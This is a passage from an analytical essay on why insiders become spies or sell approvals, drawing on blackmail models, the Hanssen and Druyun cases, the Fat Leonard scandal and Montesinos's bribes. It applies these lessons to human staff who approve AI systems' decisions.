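The Cipher Brief argues that state blackmail works only where the rule of law is absent. This is plausible for Choy's system, because a ruler who wants obedience has to spare corrupt officials who obey, and independent prosecutors might charge them anyway. But the claim doesn't hold for blackmail in general. Britain had independent courts in 1955, and Vassall's fear of them was part of why the photographs could be used to blackmail him.

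### Why coerced spies are rare and often poor

The practical difficulties of blackmail help to explain why so few of the Americans caught spying had been coerced.

A blackmailed insider usually resents the blackmailer. He may deliver as little as possible, claim to have lost access or look for a way out, and the handler often can't tell what he is holding back. He can also confess at any time, and the authorities may then use him to feed the service false information. Willing agents can also betray a handler, but a coerced agent has a reason to do so from the start.

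The insider also has reason to doubt both the threat and the reward for giving in. If the insider refuses and the blackmailer publishes, the blackmailer has used up the threat and gained nothing except perhaps a reputation for following through. If the insider obeys, the blackmailer still has the material and can ask for more. A promise to destroy it gives little assurance, because the insider can't check for copies.

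The earlier model of bribery can include these doubts. Let *H* be what exposure would cost the insider, expressed in money. Let *q* be the chance that the blackmailer exposes him if he refuses, and *r* the chance that the secret comes out even if he obeys. The chance of detection *p*, the loss *L* and the moral cost *m* are as before. Weighing the demand coldly, he would obey if

(q − r)H > pL + m

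Suppose exposure of the secret would cost the target $2 million. The chance of exposure is 80 per cent if he refuses the blackmailer's demand and 30 per cent if he obeys, so obeying reduces his expected loss from exposure by $1 million. If the demand is for a serious betrayal, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, a loss of $5 million if detected and a moral cost of $1 million, obeying has an expected cost of $2 million, so he should refuse.

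A competent blackmailer would therefore start by asking for a smaller favour. Suppose it has only a 2 per cent chance of detection and a moral cost of $100,000. The expected cost to the insider is $200,000, so he does it. But because he did it for a foreign intelligence service, its exposure would now cost him the full $5 million. With the same probabilities, obeying the next demand saves him $2.5 million. That is more than the $2 million cost of the serious betrayal, so he commits it, although the threat to expose his original secret would not have been enough to make him do so.

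This works only while he believes the threat. If he thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the service would expose its own agent, obeying saves him just $1 million, and he should refuse again. The KGB did not carry out its threat when Alsop refused, which gives some reason to doubt blackmailers. But few people are this calm when shown compromising photographs, and a blackmailer who demands an immediate answer benefits from their panic.

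Blackmailed agents can be resentful and hard to keep cooperative, which explains why a service might prefer to pay them as well. Money gives an agent a reason to do the work well, and accepting it makes him more guilty. These difficulties protect an employer less when the blackmailer wants a single approval, because a resentful employee can still give it and nobody has to keep him cooperative for years.

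### When an employer's rules create the secret

For much of the Cold War, the US government excluded gay people from sensitive work partly because blackmailers might target them. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for treating someone as a security risk, and thousands of people lost their jobs in the purges of that period. The argument was circular, since the threat of dismissal was largely what gave gay employees something to hide from the government.

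The evidence for the policy was thin from the beginning. A Senate subcommittee that supported the exclusion in 1950 relied on one example, Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War. Russia paid him large sums for the secrets he passed, and historians have since doubted that anyone blackmailed him.

In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, a 1991 study for PERSEREC, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin found that sources had identified as gay six of 117 Americans known to have spied or tried to since 1945. None of the six had spied because of blackmail, and their motives were much like those of the others.

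Sarbin's count doesn't prove that gay employees posed the same risk as others. The exclusion kept openly gay people out of jobs with access, so nobody knows how many gay employees the six should be compared with, and sources may have missed spies who hid their sexuality. But a policy that ruined so many careers needed at least a few clear cases of blackmail to justify it, and Sarbin found none among Americans. Vassall is a real case, but he was British and worked under a similar rule.

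In August 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968, which bars the government from denying access to classified information on the basis of sexual orientation alone. Coercion had already become very rare in the American records during the 1980s, so the order does little to explain the disappearance of coerced spies. A better argument for the order is that it removed one of the reasons to hide something, with no visible harm to security. The removal was incomplete because the armed forces went on discharging openly gay members until 2011, so a gay soldier with a clearance still had a secret that could end his career.

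A rule meant to keep out people who could be pressured can make existing staff easier to blackmail. Suppose a company dismisses any approver of AI actions who turns out to have a gambling debt. Approvers who already work there will hide their debts, and a lender can then pressure them by threatening to tell the company. The company would do better to move an indebted approver away from payments for a while and help with the debt.

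### Safe disclosure and its limits

The obvious remedy is safe disclosure, which lets insiders report a secret or a threat without losing their jobs for it. The insider from the model, who faces a demand for the small first favour, can illustrate its effect.

| What the insider does | Expected cost if reporting leads to dismissal | Expected cost if reporting is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Does the favour | $0.8m | $0.8m |
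| Refuses and says nothing | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Reports the threat | $2m | $0.2m |

Doing the favour costs him $200,000, plus a 30 per cent chance that the $2 million secret comes out anyway. If reporting gets him dismissed, it costs him as much as exposure, so he does the favour. If the employer instead keeps anyone who comes forward, reporting might cost him only some embarrassment, valued at $200,000 in the table. Reporting is then his best choice. The figures are invented, but the order of the options is plausible, and the employer can change it without knowing anything about the blackmailer.

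US guidelines for granting clearances already apply part of this idea by counting prompt and honest disclosure in a person's favour. An employer could extend it to approvers by naming someone outside their chain of command to take reports of threats, and by letting approvers step back from a decision while that person investigates. The policy has to be in place before anyone is threatened, since Vassall could not have negotiated one with the Admiralty while the KGB was blackmailing him.

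An employer can promise only what it controls. It can't save a marriage, and a company can't grant immunity for a serious crime. Nor can it promise to keep someone whose secret is that they harassed a colleague, because the colleague was harmed. An insider whose relatives abroad are threatened may not dare to report the threat unless somebody can protect those relatives. Disclosure also becomes harder after the first favour, so employers have good reason to treat an early confession leniently and to say in advance that they will.

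The reports themselves can become kompromat, as Alsop's account did when Hoover used it. The same risk arose when background investigation records on 21.5 million people were stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft that the agency revealed in 2015 and American officials attributed to China. The forms asked applicants about matters such as debts, drug use and mental health. People had answered honestly to show that nobody could blackmail them, and a foreign government may now hold their answers. Their employer already knew the answers, which made them less useful for threatening dismissal, but they may not have told their families. An employer should therefore record as little as it can, restrict who may read the records and delete them when the risk has passed.

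Senior people face a further difficulty, because they may have no manager to tell and a great deal to lose.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found that he had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer. The agencies reportedly believed she was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reported affair, and China has denied trying to ensnare him, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

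On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry, saying it had "no reason to believe" that the matter had compromised national security or company secrets. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after allegations of affairs with Alice Huang and at least two employees. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that, within days of the resignation, the board's chair said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The inquiry would continue.

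The government gave its assurance without a full investigation. AsiaOne's *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes people familiar with the matter saying that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang. The department relied on its continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, which had found no evidence that he was acting for China or had knowingly transferred sensitive technology there. That assessment could change as the investigations proceed. American spy agencies had collected information about Alice Huang but had not opened a counterintelligence investigation of Jensen Huang. Reuters could not reach her or confirm that she had links to Chinese intelligence.

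Huang then testified to Congress. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a statement on 1 December he acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang but said he had not believed she was a spy. He also said that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information and that the government had never briefed him about her. According to *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), lawmakers said he also told them that she had unmonitored access to his computer at least once, though this does not prove that she copied anything. On 3 December a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Several lawmakers from both parties remained unconvinced.

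As of 5 December 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had blackmailed or recruited Huang. An undisclosed affair with a suspected agent could give a blackmailer an opportunity, but blackmail also requires a threat and a demand, and no public account describes either. Alice Huang is reportedly suspected of gathering information, which would not have required his knowing help.

The case is still relevant to disclosure. Huang told senators, "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company," and said the board had not asked him directly until recently (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had also held a high-level US security clearance, which generally requires holders to report close relationships with foreign nationals. A Republican congressman said Huang told House members he knew essentially nothing about his clearance or its reporting requirements.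 The clearance ended when he resigned, and the government had not restored it by 4 December (CBS News, *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*, 2026).

A board could have an independent director ask every senior executive each year about close relationships with customers, suppliers and staff. An executive could still lie, but he would not have to raise the subject himself, and he would already know whom to tell if somebody threatened him.

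## Ego and grievance

Ego, the E in MICE, covers at least four motives. Some insiders want recognition for their talents. Others resent a slight, such as a missed promotion. Some enjoy the excitement of a secret life, and some want to please a particular person.

These differences matter to an employer. A promotion might satisfy an approver who wants recognition, and a fair hearing might satisfy one who feels cheated of a promotion. Neither would have much effect on an approver who is bored and enjoys fooling colleagues, or on one whose brother has asked for a favour.

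Michael Walker, a young Navy seaman, joined his father John's spy ring "for the money and to please my father". East German intelligence officers started love affairs with lonely secretaries in West German offices. Charney and Irvin distinguish these "Romeo" operations from sexual blackmail, because the secretaries often cooperated out of real affection. They note that insiders who spy out of resentment often still consider themselves patriots, because they resent their agency, not their country. If asked about their loyalty, such people would probably give a sincere and reassuring answer.

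PERSEREC's coders record the four motives related to ego and grievance separately, which makes "ego" look rare. Only 1 of the 67 recent spies Herbig studied had recognition as a strong motive. Adding those who acted mainly from disgruntlement or ingratiation raises the number to 18. If weaker motives are included, the four make up 65 of the 134 motives recorded for that group. That share is less significant than it seems, because a category broad enough to include both hatred of a boss and love for a father will always be large.

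### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen is often cited as a spy driven by ego, although he said he spied for money. After his arrest, the Webster Commission interviewed him four times for *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also interviewed him at length, along with many of his colleagues, friends and relatives, for *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

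Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 after four years in the Chicago police. His father, a lieutenant there, had emotionally abused him. Hanssen loved James Bond films from an early age, and he collected things a spy might own, such as a Walther PPK pistol and a shortwave radio.

In November 1979, eight months after moving to counterintelligence work in New York, Hanssen took a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He told the GRU he was an FBI agent but did not give his name. He also betrayed "Top Hat", a senior GRU officer secretly working for the United States, because he feared Top Hat might be a threat to him. The GRU paid him at least $21,000.

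This first period ended in the spring of 1981, when his wife, Bonnie, found him reading a GRU message in their basement. Hanssen said he confessed to a priest, who absolved him, told him he need not turn himself in and suggested giving the money to charity. In the Webster Commission's slightly different account, he broke off contact when the FBI transferred him to Washington, and he also told a lawyer. In both accounts, at least two people knew something about his spying almost 20 years before the FBI did.

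He volunteered again in October 1985, this time to the KGB, which he considered more professional and better paying. He wrote under the name "Ramon Garcia" and said nothing about his earlier work for the GRU. He asked for $100,000 and received $50,000. His letter named three Soviet officers who were working for the Americans. Aldrich Ames had already betrayed them, and the Soviet authorities executed two and imprisoned the third.

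Over the next six years, Hanssen gave the KGB thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war. He and his handlers exchanged packages through dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves something for the other to collect, so they never had to meet. Many of the documents could only have come from the FBI, so his disguise was far from perfect. He even suggested that the KGB recruit his best friend. By the time he stopped in December 1991, the KGB had paid him at least $500,000 in cash, plus three diamonds.

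Hanssen said he stopped spying out of guilt. The inspector general's investigators doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for a spy.

Hanssen tried the GRU again in July 1993. He went up to one of its officers in the garage of the man's block of flats, said he was from the FBI and tried to give him a package about double agents. The officer refused it, and Russia protested to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation but didn't identify Hanssen, who followed its progress on the bureau's computer system.

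That system also helped draw him back in 1999. While searching it, he discovered that the FBI was hunting for a Russian spy and suspected a CIA officer. The spy was Hanssen himself. He told investigators that he had decided to "save" the CIA officer by warning the Russians. He was also badly in debt, and the Russians soon paid him another $50,000.

The FBI identified him in late 2000 and offered him a senior post at headquarters so that it could watch him. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he was due to retire, after he had left a package at a dead drop. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence in 2002 and died in prison in 2023. Soviet and Russian intelligence had given him about $600,000 in cash and diamonds, and said they had put another $800,000 in a Moscow bank for him.

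### Money or ego?

Hanssen told the Webster Commission that he had struggled to support a growing family in New York on an FBI salary and had only wanted to "get a little money" and get out. Some of his behaviour supports this. He complained that the GRU's first payment was too small. On the day he approached the officer in the garage, he asked his mother for $10,000. She had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s but told him in 1997 that she was running out of money. By 1999 he had credit card debts, car loans and school fees to pay, and he aimed to get $100,000 from the Russians.

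But he did not behave like someone who spied only for money. By his own account, he gave several thousand dollars of the GRU's money to Mother Teresa's nuns. In 1985 he accepted half the price he had asked for and kept delivering material, and he earned far less than Ames did. He said he approached the GRU in 1993 partly because he "felt pity" for it and wanted it to know which of its sources were double agents. He called his obsession with espionage an "addiction". When his handlers failed to collect a package in 2000, he seemed more hurt at being ignored than concerned about payment, writing "I hate silence" in a letter that Herbig quotes.

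Ego could have motivated Hanssen even though he hid his identity from the KGB, because the KGB could still admire him under his alias, Ramon Garcia. It congratulated him on his promotion in 1990 and wished him the best in his life and career. He could also enjoy having fooled colleagues whose job was to catch spies.

Grievance doesn't explain the timing of Robert Hanssen's spying well. His career was advancing when he started spying in 1979 and when he resumed in 1985. His worst professional setback came in April 1994, when the FBI removed him as head of a unit he had managed badly. It then sent him to a job at the State Department that took up only a few hours a day. He had good reason to be resentful and plenty of free time, but he didn't contact the Russians again for five years.

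The Office of the Inspector General concluded that among his reasons for beginning to spy were low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intellectual superiority, a fascination with espionage, the money and a belief that he could get away with it. It thought the flaws he brought into the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there. That seems about right for 1979, but money better explains his return in 1999, when he had a definite debt and target. Still, debt alone hardly explains why a trained counterintelligence agent would take the risk of approaching a foreign officer in a garage.

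### How the FBI missed him

The lack of checks on Hanssen may matter more for preventing another case like this than his exact mix of motives. In 25 years he never took a lie detector test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and the FBI reinvestigated his background only once. He hid some of the KGB's cash at home in a gym bag, which sometimes held $100,000, and put some in a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

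The FBI's computer system could record who searched for what, but nobody reviewed the records unless someone had already been accused. Hanssen repeatedly searched the system for his own name, his address and his dead drops, searches that would have been very hard to explain.

The FBI had several warnings about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor let the matter drop. In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers, became nervous and reported the break-in himself, saying he had meant to demonstrate weak security. His managers believed him. Later, technicians found a password-breaking program on his machine, and he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Meanwhile, the FBI was so sure the spy worked at the CIA that it sent the Justice Department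 a 70-page report on a CIA officer who was innocent.

Hanssen told his debriefers that "if I had thought that the risk of detection was very great", he would never have spied. He had an obvious interest in blaming the FBI, but the claim fits his behavior. He thought financial disclosure would have deterred him most. The FBI has since introduced many of the checks it lacked, although Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that some improvements were still incomplete six years after his arrest.

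### Project Slammer

One famous case can't show how common such motives are. Project Slammer, the interview programme that Wilder drew on, tried to study many spies in the same way. Between 1985 and 1998, staff from eight federal agencies interviewed 45 convicted American spies for an average of 14 hours each, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*. They also spoke to 38 relatives, colleagues and others who had been close to 26 of the spies.

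The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes findings from interviews conducted by the end of 1989, all with men, most of whom had volunteered. Charney and Irvin put the number interviewed in this first stage at 30. When he began spying, the typical spy believed that he was special, deserved better and had no easier way out of his situation. He didn't think he was a bad person, and he saw espionage as a victimless crime.

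He also reasoned, conveniently, that the information would be harder to steal if it really mattered. Hanssen also pointed to weak security. He admitted that what he had done was criminal, but accused the FBI of "criminal negligence" for leaving so much on its computer system.

Slammer's interim report supports the idea that many spies feel undervalued. But like Herbig's study, it does not compare spies with loyal colleagues, and many people in any large office probably think they are special and deserve better.

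A second problem is that the spies were in prison when they described what they had believed when they started spying. According to the Intelligence Community Staff, they felt remorse only after they were caught, and mostly over their own stress and the pain to their families. If arrest changed how they felt about the crime, it may also have changed how they remembered their reasons. Wilson (2012), in *Reversal Theory*, a study of spies' motives based on published accounts, expects "some rationalization, exaggeration, and outright lying" from such statements. Spies may also have an incentive to say they felt ignored, since that will usually get them more sympathy than saying they wanted money.

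### A private sense of failure

David Charney, the psychiatrist who wrote with Irvin, has a more ambitious theory. His *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010) draws mainly on three spies whose defence teams he advised: Hanssen, fellow FBI agent Earl Pitts, and Brian Regan, who worked at the agency that runs American spy satellites. Charney could see each of them for up to two hours a week for a year, about 100 hours in all, which is far longer than Slammer's interviewers had. He also studied published accounts of most other American cases.

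Charney argues that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". Espionage is then an attempt to feel competent and important again. It works until the spy starts to feel trapped, lonely and dependent on his handler.

The theory helps explain why money and ego are hard to separate. Ames said in a later interview that he had wanted the money less for what it could buy than because it "said Rick Ames was not a failure". Heuer similarly argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a security briefing for US government staff, that people value money even more for the success and self-esteem it symbolises than for what it buys. On this view, the $50,000 Ames asked for was both a way to pay his debts and evidence that he had succeeded.

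However, the words "privately defined" make the theory very hard to disprove, because even a spy whose career was going well can be said to have failed by some standard of his own. Hanssen's removal from his unit in 1994 looks like the kind of humiliation that should have sent him back to the Russians, and it didn't. Charney could reply that Hanssen privately cared about something else, but that kind of reply could explain any date, so the theory can't predict when someone will turn to spying.

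Three spies are a very small sample, and all of them had lawyers trying to reduce their punishment. Charney thinks they were more open with him because he was on their side. That is plausible, but his being on their side also gave them a reason to describe themselves as wounded instead of greedy. His theory is best treated as a good description of how some spies come to see their own lives, and as a source of questions to ask about others.

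### Blame without control

People who approve the decisions of AI systems may be unusually exposed to both sides of this motive. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to assess claims, and an employee signs off 300 of its proposed payments a day, or one every 84 seconds. She refuses about three. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the auditors will question her personally.

The approver could reasonably feel important, because no money moves without her consent, or useless, because 297 of the 300 payments would have been the same if she had stayed at home. An approver who feels important may enjoy being courted by people who want her consent. One who feels useless but still takes the blame has a grievance, and a stranger who appreciates her expertise would offer something her employer doesn't.

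A grievance could also lead an approver to knowingly approve something she should refuse, without any recruiter paying, persuading or threatening her. Suppose she notices that the system is about to pay an obviously false claim. Her managers have ignored her warnings about such errors, so she approves the payment, hoping the loss will finally show them how unreliable the system is. A less destructive approver with the same grievance might refuse everything doubtful and let the queue grow, which her managers could at least see easily.

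All of this is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Her examples, which include aircraft accidents, concern how others assign blame, not how operators feel about it or whether it makes them disloyal.

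The morale figure in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) should be ignored, because in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper reported that 82 per cent of scientists at a materials company were less satisfied with their work after they went from thinking up new materials to judging an AI system's suggestions, which is almost exactly the change that approvers experience.

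*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) provides better evidence. In experiments with more than 3,500 people, some used AI for a first task, such as writing or brainstorming, and then everyone did a different task alone. Those who had used AI reported less interest and more boredom in the second task. However, these were short online exercises, and the participants were using AI to help with their own work. Approving an AI system's work all day could be more boring, or the responsibility could make it more interesting.

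A company could partly test the hypothesis on its own staff. It could choose half its approvers at random, credit them by name for each bad proposal they stop, and then insert some false claims to see which half catches more. This would show whether recognition makes people more careful. It would be much harder to measure whether recognition also makes them more loyal, because deliberate bad approvals should be rare.

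### A hearing or a way out

The usual proposal is to listen to aggrieved staff before they act on their grievances. There is some evidence that this helps with minor dishonesty. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two of its plants. Theft rose at both, but much less at the plant where managers carefully explained the cut and apologised. With so few plants, other differences between them could have contributed to the result. Stealing from a factory is also very different from betraying a secret or approving a fraud.

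The effect of a hearing on serious betrayal may be impossible to measure. In the earlier example of an organisation with a million insiders, eight aggrieved people betrayed it in a year. Suppose that number fell to four after the organisation introduced a new complaints procedure. Even if the procedure had no effect, chance would produce four or fewer betrayals in about one year in ten. The employer would need many years of records to be confident that the procedure worked, so it should offer fair hearings mainly because they are fair, with less betrayal as a likely bonus.

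A hearing also suits only some of the motives under E. It might settle a dispute over a promotion, but Hanssen had no particular complaint to bring in 1979. Someone who enjoys beating the system needs tighter controls, and regular reviews of Hanssen's computer searches would have been more effective than a sympathetic manager.

Charney's *NOIR White Paper* proposes a small government office, independent of the intelligence agencies, where people who are already spying could stop and turn themselves in on agreed terms. Other branches would help troubled employees and find new jobs for those who need to leave. Slammer gives this idea some support, since several imprisoned spies had thought about giving themselves up but didn't know how to ask without being caught.

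Hanssen's first period of spying shows what such an office might achieve. In 1981 he stopped and told his wife and a priest what he had done. If he had told the government too, it might have been able to get Top Hat to safety before the Soviets executed him, and the far worse betrayals of 1985 to 1991 might not have happened.

One objection is that an easy way out makes people less afraid to start spying. NOIR4USA promotes the idea, and its *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* answers that punishment should stay severe for spies who are caught, which would push them to turn themselves in first. Its *Benefits of the NOIR Concept* predicts that spies would hand over less as soon as they began to consider coming forward. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither paper gives results from a working programme.

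Approvers need a much simpler version, because most of those who want a way out will have done nothing wrong. An employer could let any approver move to other work without losing pay or rank or having to explain why. It could also promise leniency to anyone who reports their own bad approval within a day, while the company may still be able to stop the payment.

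## When the thing sold is an approval

The buyer of an approval may need only one decision from the insider, whereas the buyers of Ames's and Hanssen's information wanted a steady supply. In 2000 Darleen Druyun, the US Air Force's top career procurement official, agreed to pay Boeing about $412 million in a settlement over a contract clause. The US Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about government contracts, reports in *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company* (2005) that she later admitted Boeing's help to her had influenced the decision.

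An insider who sells an approval doesn't have to copy a file, carry it past a guard or leave it under a bridge. The FBI might have caught Hanssen by reviewing his computer searches, but a reviewer would see nothing unusual in an approver opening a request and approving it.

Someone who sells an approval gives it under their own name and hides only the reason, while a spy hides the act itself. After a leak, investigators know that somebody has committed a crime but have to find out who. In one such search, the FBI spent years suspecting an innocent CIA officer. After a bad approval, investigators know at once who gave it, but they may never establish that it was a crime, because an honest person could have made the same mistake. This protects someone who sells a single approval better than someone who sells many, because repeatedly favouring the same supplier leaves a list of decisions that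 an auditor can count.

### Darleen Druyun

Druyun managed the Air Force's buying from 1993 to 2002. In 2000 she asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs for her daughter and her daughter's boyfriend, according to court papers released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2004). Boeing hired both that autumn.

Boeing was then competing with three other companies to modernise the cockpit electronics of the C-130 transport aircraft, a programme worth more than $4 billion. Druyun summoned the officials scoring the bids to Washington five times before the companies submitted their final offers. The officials had rated part of Boeing's bid "green", meaning acceptable. She said she was not convinced it wasn't "blue", meaning exceptional, and they raised the rating. When they listed four strengths in part of Lockheed Martin's bid, she told them to combine the four into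 one.

*Air Force Procurement* (Gordon, 2005), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on GAO's findings, gives another example. The officials wrote that one of Boeing's proposed methods "tends to induce problems". Druyun, who went on to choose Boeing in June 2001, had them cross this out and write that Boeing would work out the details after it had won. The contracting officer also emailed almost everyone involved, telling them to delete any ratings that individual evaluators had suggested, because a mismatch with the final rating would be "protest fodder".

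None of this looked like corruption at the time. A senior official who challenges her staff's ratings may be doing her job, and Druyun had a reputation for being demanding. The losing companies complained only in October 2004, after she had confessed. Even then, the Air Force argued there was "no evidence" she had influenced the evaluators. GAO rejected this after questioning nine government witnesses and reading the notes of her meetings. The notes were more than three years old, but they meant little to anyone who didn't know about the two jobs.

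The delay also made the decision hard to reverse. GAO could not work out which of the four bids should have won. Boeing had been doing the work for over three years, so GAO recommended a new competition for the installation phase and asked the Air Force to study whether it could reopen the rest.

By 2002 Druyun was overseeing negotiations to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing for about $20 billion. She was also planning to retire, and her daughter emailed Sears to tell him so and describe the job her mother wanted. On 17 October Druyun met Sears in a private room at Orlando airport. She told him that they should not be discussing a job because she had not withdrawn from Boeing matters, but they discussed one anyway. The next day Sears emailed his colleagues about the "non-meeting" and suggested a salary of $250,000 with a $50,000 bonus. Four days later, Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting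 about a fair price for the tankers. She withdrew from Boeing matters on 5 November and started work at the company in January 2003. *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, an Air Force news report by Jablonski, cites court records showing that she agreed to a higher price for the tankers in those negotiations.

Money only partly explains this. The day before the airport meeting, Druyun had verbally accepted a job at Lockheed Martin, and she told Sears that Boeing's pay offer was similar. Ego may have mattered more, since her daughter wrote that Druyun wanted a post like chief operating officer.

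Family seems to have mattered most to Druyun. She told the court that she felt indebted to Boeing for employing her daughter and future son-in-law. Burkett would call this reciprocation, although Druyun had asked for the favour herself. The prosecutor called the tanker terms "a parting gift to Boeing" and an attempt to ingratiate herself, according to Fox News' *Former Air Force Official Gets 9 Months in Boeing Contract Conspiracy*. Her account needs some caution, because gratitude reflects better on her than greed. But she gave it only after failing a lie detector test, and it was much more damaging than her earlier claim that she had broken the rules only technically.

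Druyun's new job, rather than her decisions, exposed her. In the summer of 2003, journalists asked why Boeing had hired the official who negotiated the tanker deal, and Boeing brought in outside lawyers. Druyun emailed Sears a version of events that left out their meeting in Orlando, and he agreed to support it. His calendar and his email about the "non-meeting" contradicted both of their accounts.

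Druyun received nine months in prison. She also admitted giving investigators false information in two interviews, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). Sears pleaded guilty too, and the government cancelled the tanker lease. Boeing paid $615 million in a settlement that also covered its use of a competitor's documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006).

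If Druyun had retired without joining Boeing, the C-130 decision might never have been discovered. Her daughter had worked for the company for nearly three years before the press reported it. An employer can ask approvers once a year where their close relatives work and whether they are looking for a job themselves. Either answer would have been enough to reassign Boeing's contracts to another official without proving anything about Druyun's motives.

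The Defense Science Board's *Management Oversight in Acquisition Organizations* (2005), a review the Pentagon ordered after the case, also blamed the concentration of power. Druyun chose suppliers, negotiated contracts, set fees and influenced her subordinates' careers. For about 47 of her 118 months in the post, she had no appointed superior in the Air Force's acquisition office. The board recommended dividing these powers among several people, rotating senior officials and requiring whoever picks a supplier to justify the choice in writing.

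### Leonard Francis and the US Navy

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman whom sailors called "Fat Leonard", ran a company that supplied fuel, tugboats and sewage disposal to US Navy ships in Asian ports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he and his company gave bribes of more than $500,000 in cash and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars each on prostitutes, travel, meals and luxury gifts. In return, Navy personnel argued for his company when contracts came up and told him what his competitors had bid. Francis overcharged the Navy by tens of millions of dollars.

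Some officers could also influence where ships went. Captain Daniel Dusek admitted accepting meals, hotel rooms and prostitutes from Francis, who wrote to an employee that Dusek was "a golden asset" for steering aircraft carriers into the company's most profitable ports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Dusek was sentenced to 46 months in prison. A single choice of port would hardly have looked suspicious, because a planner can have many good reasons to prefer one port to another.

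Besides trading decisions, officers gave Francis classified information about ships' movements and warned him about investigations of his company. The warnings made their other favours safer to grant.

The officers' main motive seems to have been greed, but for pleasure and status more than for cash. Francis also entertained them in person, so some may have thought of him as a generous friend. Any officer who accepted a prostitute had given Francis material for blackmail, whether or not Francis ever threatened to use it.

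One of Francis's informants was a Navy investigator, John Beliveau. Once Beliveau's colleagues realised somebody was leaking, they planted false reports that they had closed the case. They arrested Francis in San Diego in September 2013. He then told the authorities about hundreds of Navy personnel, from petty officers to admirals. Much of the later evidence therefore came from the man who had paid the bribes. Anyone who sells an approval faces this risk, because a briber who gets caught can shorten his sentence by naming the people he bribed.

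Francis fled house arrest in 2022 and was back in American custody by the end of 2023. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in November 2024. By then, the same judge had replaced several officers' felony convictions with misdemeanours because of misconduct by prosecutors. In a September 2026 newspaper column, *‘Fat Leonard’ Corrupted The Navy. Will Trump Pardon Him?*, Downey (2026) reported that Francis intended to ask for a pardon and that many of those involved would probably escape justice.

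### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, the Peruvian intelligence chief, filmed the people he bribed and kept their receipts. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to win President Alberto Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the money | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
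|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 each | $250,000 for all judges |
| Members of Congress | $5,000–$20,000 each | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million per channel | Over $3 million |

The figure for judges is partly a guess because McMillan and Zoido had no payment data for 26 of them, but the gap is still very large. A judge typically got two or three times his official salary, while the most popular television channel got about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. The owners of another channel took $500,000 a month to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired.

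Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido think this only partly explains the higher bribes, since the channels were heavily in debt. They put more weight on how easily Montesinos could do without any one person. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch sides and another five to stay where they were and inform for him. He had two votes to spare, so no single member could demand a fortune. On the Supreme Court, three of five judges were enough. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could have exposed him, so each owner could charge more.

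Unlike courts and parties, television could also show millions of people at once what the government had done, and each viewer would know that the others had seen it too. This matters because people are more willing to protest if they expect others to join them.

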